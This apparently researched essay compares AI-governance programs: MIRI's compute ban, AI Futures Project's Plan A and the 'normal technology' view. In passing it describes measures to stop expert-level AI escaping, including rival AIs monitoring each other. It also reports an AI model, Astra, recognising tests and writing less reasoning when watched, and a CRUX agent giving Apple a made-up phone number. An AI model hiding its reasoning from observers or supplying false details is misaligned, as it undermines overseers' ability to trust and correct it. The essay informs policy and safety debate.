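MIRI's researchers think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so they want to stop countries from building it. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. According to Scher and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the ban allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. People could keep using existing models.

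Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, they would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup>. Secretly violating the main ban would therefore be very slow, but many smaller runs that need approval could go unnoticed.

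The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues say that banning research is normally a bad idea but see no alternative, because better algorithms would make the training limit less effective, sometimes suddenly. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability about sevenfold, which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress.

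An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could admit other powerful states later. Countries that stayed outside would face export controls and sanctions. If one of them kept working towards superintelligence, members could take further steps to disrupt the project. MIRI therefore also relies on something like sabotage as a last resort, but a coalition would carry it out under agreed rules and with better information from inspections.

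The ban would end when the danger had passed. Possible conditions for ending it include a record of solving misalignment problems over several years, expert agreement on the methods, and strong controls against misuse. These conditions leave much to judgement. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might settle for a shorter halt, and think five years could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

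Proponents of an agreement acknowledge that the world would lose useful AI, America would lose its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. A country that left the agreement might also build superintelligence quickly, because it would still have its existing chips. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could delay superintelligence by a decade or more, but would also take away the AI that people already use.

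### Plan A, step by step

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its recommendation as a story in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Larsen, Lifland, Dean and Kokotajlo wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten that America makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when that benefits them.

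The deal begins in 2029 with each government telling the other where its AI chips are. Both governments move their chips to licensed data centres and admit each other's inspectors. Auditors at the chip factories make sure new chips go only to licensed customers.

Training then pauses for about six months while engineers set up the monitoring equipment. Companies keep serving customers with their existing models.

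When training resumes, companies have to publish almost everything about it, including model designs, training methods and safety techniques. Logs from research data centres appear on a public website in real time, while customers' conversations stay private. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says he prefers this to monthly visits by government auditors, because a company could do forbidden work between visits or disguise it as safety research. Rival companies would quickly recognise such a trick. Some of his co-authors thought that ordinary audits would probably be enough.

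Although Plan A is supposed to spread AI widely, companies would not publish their models' weights. Kokotajlo does not want terrorists to get copies and remove the training that makes them refuse dangerous requests. Anyone could use the models, and companies in many countries could copy the published methods, but users would depend on servers that someone else controls.

In the early 2030s, America and China raise a shared ceiling on AI ability. They also use tradable compute permits to limit economic growth to one doubling a year. That is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. Alexander thinks even small differences in growth could start another arms race. If two economies began at the same size and one grew by 150 percent a year and the other by 100 percent, the first would be about nine times larger after ten years.

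In the story, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and the government supports everyone with a dividend. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept this forecast. The deal's safety measures do not depend on the forecast, but some of the deal's appeal does, because the promised wealth gives countries a reason to join.

Under the plan, AI progress halts in the mid-2030s, when systems perform like the best human experts but work faster and more cheaply. The plan relies mainly on keeping these systems from escaping, since nobody can yet be sure of their goals. Guards search people for storage devices, network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from rival companies and countries monitor each other.

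The expert-level systems then work on alignment. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast, could plausibly solve the problem in a few years. The halt can continue indefinitely if they fail. If they succeed, governments give AI the final say over a few critical powers, such as launching nuclear weapons, around 2040, while human leaders continue to make policy. Governments allow superintelligence only after this handover.

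If the deal collapses before that, each side destroys the computing capacity that the other has built since the deal began. Kokotajlo suggests two methods. Chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Governments could also build their new data centres within the rival's reach, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Seizing or wrecking a data centre there would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at one in Virginia.

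### The odds

The AI Futures Project gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites individual estimates of 3 to 15 percent, and Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt the plan. Friedman adds that, by the AI Futures Project's own analysis, the agreement has about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

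The group has also tested the idea in tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten of its roughly 100 exercises started with America and China interested in such a deal. These ended much better on average, but some still ended in disaster. In about two, the players limited compute without learning what companies used it for. The limits were so strict that safety research made little progress, and a new American administration then removed them. In another, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

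Ten exercises run by the people who designed the plan are weak evidence that it would work, though they are more useful for finding ways it could fail. The other exercises suggest that agreement may come too late. In about four of them, countries shut down most AI development only after an AI system had escaped, and by then at least one government was running a secret project.

### Deciding what is safe

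Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve a dangerous system, especially in the first years of the deal. Plan A has no formal procedure for deciding what is safe. He imagines a Chinese company developing AI that learns continuously on the job, which could break existing safety techniques. If the Chinese regulator allowed it and America objected, the two governments would argue, and America might threaten tariffs. America would destroy data centres only if it were extremely frightened.

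Kokotajlo replies that regulators will have to make such judgements in any plan that eventually produces superintelligence. Under Plan A they would have more time and information, and rival companies would point out weaknesses in each other's safety claims. This is better than letting companies judge themselves. But Kokotajlo also expects that a capable AI system could hide its goals, and regulators might not be able to detect this even from public logs of everything its developers did.

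Inspectors could enforce MIRI's proposed ban by measuring compute, without judging whether a model is safe. Leaders would have to make that judgment when deciding whether to lift the ban.

### What each side would give up

America would have to share its research methods with China. Kokotajlo calls this "a serious concession" but points out that America would keep its lead in compute and that negotiators could make the terms more favourable. He thinks America is less likely than China to want a deal, because a country in the lead can easily conclude that things are going well.

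Chinese leaders also have reasons to refuse a deal. Kokotajlo suspects that they do not take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. He thinks that falling behind, or incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, could change their minds. He argues that almost everyone else has reasons to support a deal, including officials who do not fear loss of control, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence could become a dictator, and other countries might go to war to prevent that.

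Friedman objects that the story assumes the political change that the policy needs. Kokotajlo answers that such changes can happen quickly. The Trump administration opposed almost all regulation of AI, then abruptly ordered restrictions that stopped the release of a Claude model. This shows that a president can act quickly, but a treaty has to last through several presidencies. Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted much longer, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026.

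### Cheating and surveillance

The AI Futures Project worked out in detail how China might cheat on an agreement by running smuggled chips in a secret data centre under a hydroelectric power station. It estimates that this effort would have less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, so cheating would not be worth the risk. A reader of the group's blog replied that China would gain anyway, because the deal would slow America down.

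This reply doesn't account for the deal slowing China's open projects too, but it is correct that a secret project could be useful without winning. The project could be insurance in case the deal failed. It could also copy every published training method, so Kokotajlo does not want the open projects to go too fast. MIRI would restrict the research itself, which would leave less to copy.

Restricting AI research would require monitoring people as well as computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Under their proposal, governments would interview some of these people, gather intelligence and encourage whistleblowers. Plan A puts less pressure on individual researchers but would still require extensive monitoring. As AI speeds up the economy, countries would confine much of the new growth to special zones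 where they could check that nobody was secretly making weapons.

A government could abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because it could give perhaps one to ten people control of superintelligence. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers and international control would reduce the potential for abuse. Kokotajlo proposes tools that would limit what governments can do with data they already collect. The argument about superintelligence is strong for someone who thinks it is near, but anyone else would be accepting the definite drawbacks of surveillance in return for speculative protection.

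### If the deal collapses

A slowdown could leave less time for safety work if it ended in a renewed race. Plan A lets countries keep building data centres, so the race would resume with much more compute. Kokotajlo says companies a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

A simple calculation gives similar results. If compute doubled every year for four years, companies would have 16 times as much by 2033. If the speed of research rose in proportion, a year's work would take about three weeks. If it rose only with the square root of compute, the work would take three months. Neither figure includes improvements in algorithms over that period.

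Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that how much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. Suppose a deal that holds reduces the risk of catastrophe to 2 percent, and that half of such deals collapse. Someone who puts the risk without a deal at 70 percent should want one even if every collapse led to catastrophe, since the total risk would be 51 percent. For someone who puts it at 10 percent, the deal would do more harm than good if a collapse raised the risk above 18 percent. Forethought thinks a collapse could raise it that much, because the extra compute could cause an intelligence explosion that scarce compute would otherwise have prevented.

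The threat to destroy new data centres is supposed to solve this problem, but governments may not carry it out. In a criticism raised in the 80,000 Hours interview, Tom Davidson notes that a country under nuclear attack has little reason not to retaliate, while one that destroys its rival's data centres can expect to lose its own and much of its economy. Kokotajlo wants the attacker's losses to be high so that nobody uses the threat in a trade dispute. He admits that if America claimed to have a safe path to superintelligence, frightened countries might still do nothing. The threat would also become less credible as economies came to depend more on AI, while the accumulated compute would become more dangerous.

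Davidson would therefore ban new data centres and allow algorithms to improve. If the deal failed, companies would need years to build more capacity. Kokotajlo considers this reasonable but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks new designs are more likely than extra chips to break existing safety techniques. Developers could also use spare compute for safer methods, such as a design whose reasoning people can read but which needs ten times as much computing power.

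*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a badly managed pause can use up political support and a technical lead without reducing the danger, but it concludes that even a simple slowdown is probably better than none. That seems right only if the risk without a slowdown is high. If the risk is lower, a government would need a convincing answer to the problem of accumulated compute before joining an agreement.

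### Coordination and central power

Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to keeping powerful AI scarce include that it would take unprecedented coordination between countries and would concentrate power. Both objections also apply to a joint slowdown.

Kokotajlo cites the alliance between America and the Soviet Union in the Second World War as a precedent for coordination on AI. The two countries had been hostile until Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and they continued to spy on each other, but their staffs worked together constantly. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials doing the same. But nobody could deny that Germany was attacking, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the danger from superintelligence, so similar cooperation on AI may not happen until after a disaster.

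Kokotajlo says that critics misunderstand how Plan A would distribute power. Each country would regulate its own companies, so no global authority would run AI development. He argues that without an intelligence explosion, a company six months ahead could not use its lead to dominate, and that publishing training methods would make it harder for a chief executive or president to build secret loyalties into a model.

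For anyone who expects an intelligence explosion, preventing one company from gaining dominance is a good reason to support an agreement. On the normal technology view, no company is about to gain such dominance, so the agreement loses its main benefit, but governments would still decide who could buy advanced chips and how capable an AI system could be. A president might use those powers against a company that had offended him. Kokotajlo recognises this danger and suggests that Congress or the courts should check the president's decisions.

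### Starting with American rules

Since publishing Plan A, Kokotajlo has changed his mind about its first step. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies and then ask China to do the same. China would take the offer more seriously if America had already made sacrifices at home. The benefits would also begin immediately rather than after long negotiations.

His forecast makes this order more sensible. In the story, the deal starts in 2029, after his median date for fully automating AI research, so the negotiations are as likely as not to begin too late.

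Scher and colleagues are less hopeful about the United States acting alone. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. But Kokotajlo proposes a slowdown, which would shrink America's lead less than a complete stop, and he would begin talks with China at the same time.

### Talks between the United States and China

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter from AI company employees, asked for less than Plan A or MIRI's ban. Under its proposal, governments could develop ways to pace automated AI research without yet agreeing to use them.

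Official talks have been even more modest. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes them as a key result of the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing. It warns that rivalry over AI makes the talks vulnerable to doubts about intentions, access and verification. American and Chinese officials also discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

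Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's term for AI. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House expected the next high-level exchange by November. Beijing called dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

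In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America had established the dialogue. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He described the incident channel as still being set up. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* adds that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of November 18–19, was supposed to advance the dialogue.

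Bessent told CNBC that at that meeting the two presidents agreed orally that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. This is the meeting's main known result, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included it. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held a formal session by the November deadline. Trump said in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful" with the technology, but he has also said that America opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of it.

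Some Americans want to go much further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence when she shared a November 22 essay by Alexandr Wang. Wang, who helped write the deterrence proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in the essay against handing society over to AI.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the two governments should start with a few narrowly defined technical risks and consider red lines or limits on releases only after they have built some trust. MIRI's staged plan for a ban also begins with building confidence. But trust has been slow to develop. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS, the university's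 security research centre.

An incident channel between two governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if one country's AI agents accidentally attacked the other's networks. But it would not show either government how close the other was to automating AI research. They would need to exchange information about their chips and training runs to learn that, and none of the measures announced so far would require them to.

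## Where the programs agree, where they conflict, and how to choose

The two programs agree on more than their public dispute suggests, and in November 2025 the people behind both published a list of what the programs have in common. Governments have adopted few of the measures in either program, even where the two agree.

### The joint essay

The list came out of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown's CSET, where Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini then wrote the first draft of an essay from his conversations with both sides, and Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen revised it until they thought it represented their views. Asterisk published it on November 12.

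All five expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like that of 2025, with people still doing most jobs, though the *AI 2027* group only barely agreed. That group accepts that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, they expect progress to speed up, but not dramatically, because automating one part of AI research will leave another as the bottleneck.

The choice between the forecasts therefore matters little for a law that legislators can revise in two years. It matters more for institutions that take many years to build, such as a chip inspectorate, and for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

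### Shared measures, different reasons

Both sides consider alignment, or training AI systems to act in line with people's values and expectations, an unsolved problem and want more research on it. Narayanan says in Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that he is glad people study the extreme risks. In Asterisk, all five recommend treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and not giving it enough power to cause a catastrophe.

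But they disagree about what would happen if alignment research failed. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that controlling AI without alignment does not seem particularly hard. The *AI 2027* group thinks controls other than alignment can work on weaker systems but will fail as AI becomes superhuman. If alignment research stalled, Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore accept continued AI progress under outside safeguards, while the *AI 2027* group would have a strong reason to stop it.

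Both sides agree that AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions, but they differ in a similar way behind that agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor see human control as a lasting goal, and they expect controlling AI to make up more and more of human work. The *AI 2027* group would consider giving important decisions to AI once someone had rigorously shown that it was trustworthy. Under Plan A, this happens around 2040.

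Both sides want governments to employ more technical experts. They also want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test systems during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor value the resulting information because it helps society respond to whatever harm arises. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think it could also reveal an approaching intelligence explosion. All five say that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an explosion will happen.

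They also agree that the spread of useful AI products is generally good. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's benefits depend on it. The *AI 2027* group thinks it brings immediate benefits, helps defenders and teaches people about AI's weaknesses, and Plan A would continue it during a slowdown.

The table compares the main measures. A dash marks a measure that is not central to that side's program.

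| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, audits and whistleblower protection | Support | Support | Both support |
| Technical expertise in government | Support | Support | Both support |
| Alignment research | Support | Support | Both support |
| No autonomous AI control of critical systems | Support | Support until AI is demonstrably trustworthy | Both support |
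| Wider use of AI products | Support | Support | Both support |
| Competition among regulators | Support | – | One supports |
| Publication of nearly all frontier training methods | – | Support under an international agreement | One supports |
| Open-weight release of highly capable models | Support cautiously | Oppose | One opposes |
| Licences to build or run powerful AI | Oppose | Support | One opposes |
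| Limits on research compute | Oppose | Support | One opposes |
| An international slowdown | Oppose | Support | One opposes |

Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition in the last two rows follows from their general argument against drastic measures that assume superintelligence will be hard to control.

### Where the programs conflict

Narayanan and Kapoor support open-weight releases because they help competition, defence and research. But someone who expects an intelligence explosion worries that any copy of a sufficiently capable model could be used to start a project that nobody monitors. Plan A instead proposes public access without published weights. A hospital, for example, could use the model, but someone else could change or withdraw it.

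Licensing raises a similar problem. To stop a dangerous project, a regulator must be able to refuse permission before anyone has been harmed, and people will disagree about whether the project is dangerous. The AI Futures Project sees this power as the reason to require licences, while Narayanan and Kapoor fear that the power would keep growing.

Both disputes stem from the question of who should control AI. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor rank the possible controllers from most to least centralised: governments, model developers, application developers, the organisations that deploy AI, and individual users. They generally want control to be as decentralised as possible, while people who want to contain a superintelligence usually want it to be highly centralised. Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about people who use AI for their own ends, including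 terrorists, governments that undermine democracy, and companies that exploit workers or customers. Central control could make some of these people more powerful. The AI Futures Project also fears concentrated power, but expects it to result from an unregulated race.

The two views conflict less over slowing down than they seem to. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use today's, and businesses would keep finding uses for them. Narayanan and Kapoor might find part of this argument attractive, since they think AI's economic effects depend more on adoption than on how fast its capabilities improve.

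They still have reasons to object to the halt. Companies improve products and methods together, defenders may need stronger models, and a government would need new powers to enforce it. Someone can accept the argument about defence without accepting their forecast. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the forecast but suggests that their policy conclusions may be right, because the West must not slow its defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

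### Why compromise is difficult

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers' natural inclination to compromise will not work here. More transparency helps on either view, so it requires no compromise. But restricting access might help contain a superintelligence while making normal AI more dangerous, and open release might make normal AI safer but a superintelligence harder to contain. A compromise such as a weak licensing system could concentrate the market and still let dangerous models spread.

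AI as Normal Technology also argues that the two views are coherent accounts of how technology changes society, so a mixture of them may contradict itself. It adds that if its own view is wrong, it is more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong.

This is a strong argument against applying a mild version of every restriction to every model, but a weaker one against a strict rule with a narrow scope. For example, a government could ban the publication of models with expert-level virology skills and leave other models alone, or restrict a new hacking capability for six months while defenders repaired their systems. Both rules would still have drawbacks, but neither would require officials to decide which view of AI's future is correct.

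Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on broader aims in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it in which people keep meaningful agency, and enough stability among rival powers to make that possible. Supporters of both programs could accept these aims and still disagree about open weights.

### The cost of acting on the wrong view

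The next table compares the programs in each possible future.

| Program | If AI is normal technology | If an intelligence explosion comes |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience and wide access | Benefits spread, and society limits most accidents and attacks | Governments have better information and safer networks but little power to stop a laboratory, and they cannot recall published weights |
| Licences, compute limits and a slowdown | Less competition, delayed products, more surveillance and possibly neglected defences | Researchers have more time to make AI safe, though Kokotajlo still puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 15% under Plan A |

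A government that wrongly treats AI as normal technology risks, at worst, human extinction or a permanent dictatorship, while one that wrongly expects an intelligence explosion can later repeal a licensing law and allow more training. This difference favours some precaution.

But governments do not always give up powers when the reason for them has gone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that terrorism after the invention of dynamite contributed to the growth of FBI surveillance. A law that reduces competition can also leave a market concentrated for a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is normal technology, gradual harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press are far more important than catastrophic risks. Focusing on superintelligence for years could leave these harms unaddressed,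 and some controls would make them worse.

### The expected-value argument

One way to compare the two mistakes is to weight each by its probability. Let *p* be the probability of an intelligence explosion. Suppose that controls reduce losses by a net amount *R* if an explosion happens and cause a loss *c* if it does not.

The expected benefit of the controls is *pR*, and their expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. They are worth having if *pR* > (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, if *p* > *c*/(*c* + *R*).

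| Loss averted in an explosion (*R*) | Controls pay if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| *c* | 50% |
| 4*c* | 20% |
| 19*c* | 5% |
| 100*c* | About 1% |

Someone who thinks an explosion unlikely may therefore still support controls. If *R* is 100 times *c*, a 5 percent chance of an explosion is more than enough to justify them. If *R* is only four times *c*, someone who puts the chance at 5 percent should oppose them.

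A government should make this comparison separately for each measure. A duty to report incidents costs little, so even a small chance of an explosion may justify it. A worldwide limit on training costs much more, so it requires a higher *p* or a larger *R*. The calculation should count only the loss a measure would prevent beyond what cheaper measures would prevent. If audits and better security would already prevent half of the loss, the calculation for a licensing law should count only what the law would prevent of the other half.

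### Three objections

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that *p* has no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of similar drivers, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules and the deck. AI risk has neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

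How much this matters depends on *R*. Suppose that estimates of *p* range from 0.1 to 10 percent. If *R* is 4*c*, all of them are below the 20 percent threshold, so the forecasters can agree to reject the controls. If *R* is 100*c*, the threshold of about 1 percent falls within the range, and the choice depends on which forecasters the government believes. Poor estimates are therefore a serious problem when *R* is large enough for a small *p* to justify the controls.

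People also dispute the value of *R*. Some count the loss of all future generations and treat extinction as almost infinitely bad. The threshold then falls towards zero, so any possibility of an explosion would justify almost any restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor call such conclusions absurd.

They also object that controls might increase the danger, for instance by making a leak more damaging. Suppose a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as *c*. If controls reduce its chance during an explosion from 50 to 40 percent, *R* is 100*c*. But if they raise it from 50 to 51 percent, *R* is −10*c*, and no value of *p* can justify them.

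A government may not know which of these effects to expect. If it thinks controls are equally likely to reduce the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points or raise it by eight, the average reduction is one point. *R* is then only 10*c*, and the threshold rises from about 1 percent to about 9 percent. This objection is especially strong against a slowdown that lets chips accumulate, because the race could resume with far more compute. It is weak against whistleblower protection, which is unlikely to make an explosion more dangerous.

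Their last objection is that restrictions on liberty must not rest on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A licensing law forbids some people to build models, whereas funding better defences only takes tax money. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can quantify the harm of violating this principle, so *c* leaves it out. They cite the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their own interests, but others were scholars and advocates of progress, many of whom, in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority.

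The principle still allows some precautions. Someone who rejects the idea of superintelligence can still accept security rules for a laboratory whose agents have broken into another company's systems. People exposed to a risk are also owed a justification, and they did not agree to let companies take that risk. According to Rodriguez, two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. This shows that leaving companies alone is also controversial, though it does not settle what the government owes the other third.

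### Declining to estimate is also a choice

A government that imposes no controls because *p* is unknown gets the same result as one that judges *p* to be below the threshold. A government also cannot postpone every choice, because companies will keep training and releasing models while it waits.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they do choose policies, using the test by which they defend resilience, which is whether a policy is harmless even if its assumptions are false. But they admit that open-weight releases may fail this test, and they still recommend cautious support for them "for now". That recommendation makes sense only if they consider superintelligence unlikely to come soon, which is a rough judgment about *p*, even without a number.

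They also describe their forecast as the median outcome, which leaves room for less likely ones. An outcome with a probability of 5 percent would matter a great deal if *R* were 100*c*. The AI Futures Project makes a related objection to calling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority. Research might one day reduce the estimate of a risk to zero, and that is a reason to do the research, but it does not make the estimate zero today.

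Still, the need to choose does not show that strict controls are the right choice. *Radical Optionality* suggests that governments focus on keeping their options open. It assumes there is a real possibility that AI will be as transformative as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years, but that its abilities, benefits and risks are deeply uncertain. A government following this advice would train inspectors and prepare legal powers before deciding whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policymakers to be ready to change course. They might object to powers that are too easy to use, so the law would have to specify what evidence is needed to use the powers and when they expire.

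### Evidence as a goal of policy

If the two sides cannot agree on *p*, governments can at least try to learn more about it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers, as well as researchers, to treat this as a major policy goal in its own right.

They would fund more research on what happens after someone gains access to a model. Researchers know very little about how criminals and other attackers use AI. The AI Incident Database collects useful examples from news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't notice or find interesting. Governments could require companies to report on use, risks and failures. They could also tell researchers which kinds of evidence would influence a decision. For example, several official bodies have said it is useful to compare the additional risk from open-weight models with that from closed ones.

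Narayanan and Kapoor do favour compromise on research funding, because a government can pay for research based on both views. They also recommend adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree design a study together.

The most unusual suggestion in "AI as Normal Technology" is to judge every AI policy partly by how it affects the evidence available about AI. Open-weight models let more people study AI's risks, while closed models make it easier to observe how customers use them, so a government could favor either kind partly for the evidence it would provide.

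Evidence helps only if it arrives while a government can still act on it. If *p* is 10 percent and *R* is 4*c*, imposing controls now has an expected value of −0.5*c*, so waiting is better. If *R* is instead 100*c*, acting now is worth 9.1*c*. Waiting for a warning would be worth 10*c* if the warning always came in time, because the government would avoid unnecessary controls, but only 5*c* if it came in time in half of all explosions. At this value of *R*, waiting is better only if the chance of a timely warning is above 91 percent, even if there are no false alarms and late controls work as well as early ones.

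This calculation shows why both sides can value evidence yet draw different conclusions from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect timely warnings, while Kokotajlo fears that a capable system would conceal the danger. Recent tests give his worry some support. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra recognised that researchers were testing it about half the time. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading.

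### What would change each side's mind

Apart from strong AGI within the decade, Narayanan and Kapoor have named a few developments that would count against their view. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argues that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. The two also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Researchers can test this prediction directly. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls an interview in which Narayanan said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. People could disagree about how well an assistant has to work to meet this condition.

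The AI Futures Project does not seem to have named a single test that would make it abandon its view, but it publishes detailed predictions and checks them. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on quantitative measures was roughly 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, around March 2028 instead of March 2027, which would delay the scenario but hardly refute it.

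Someone can use the same review to argue that the scenario is slightly late or that it is far from coming true, depending on which measure they choose. A critic quoted in the comments on Second Thoughts says that, by the group's own estimate, "uplift" was only 17 percent of what it had predicted. The critic objects that the 65 percent mainly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which have no direct connection to what AI can do in the real world.

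Joint indicators could solve this problem. In November 2025, the two groups said they were developing metrics to tell their two predicted futures apart in advance. No joint set seems to have appeared by late 2026, but their essay shows which observations would be useful.

| Observation | What the two sides expect | Use as an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches experts on existing benchmarks | Both thought this possible by 2027 or 2028 | Little |
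| AI still fails at simple tasks, such as booking a flight | Both would find this unsurprising in 2029; the *AI 2027* group expects a solution probably within ten years, Narayanan and Kapoor much later | Some, after 2029 |
| AI automates part of AI research | Both expect a modest speedup | Little |
| AI automates all of AI research | The *AI 2027* group expects rapid acceleration; Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside bottlenecks to remain | Strong, but possibly too late |

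The most useful indicator would show in advance how close AI is to fully automating research. Benchmarks do this poorly because developers can train models for any task that a computer can grade. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, April 2026) introduced CRUX, a project that gives AI agents a few long, realistic tasks and studies in detail what they do.

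In its first test, an agent wrote a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. This cost about $1,000, nearly all of it for checking whether Apple had approved the app. The agent's two errors were forgetting where to find its login details, so that a person had to help, and giving Apple a made-up phone number. The researchers told Apple about the result a month before publishing it, because spammers might soon submit thousands of apps this way.

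A later CRUX study addresses the intelligence-explosion forecast directly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credits for experiments.

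The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to those of the original authors, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of finding a better approach. They left more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

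Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the results, and they may have preferred their own methods. Both models are also older than Astra. The study is good evidence that these agents lacked research judgment, but it doesn't show which view is right, because AI also masters coding before research in *AI 2027*.

The trend over repeated tests would be more informative. If new models kept succeeding at the engineering but failing at the research for several years, forecasts of an imminent explosion would become much less plausible. If the graders began to accept the agents' papers, Narayanan and Kapoor's judgment that AI is nowhere close to recursive self-improvement would become doubtful. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models. CRUX's 17 founding members have varied expectations about AI, but none of them wrote *AI 2027*. Results would persuade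 more people if Kokotajlo's group helped choose the papers and both sides predicted the scores beforehand.
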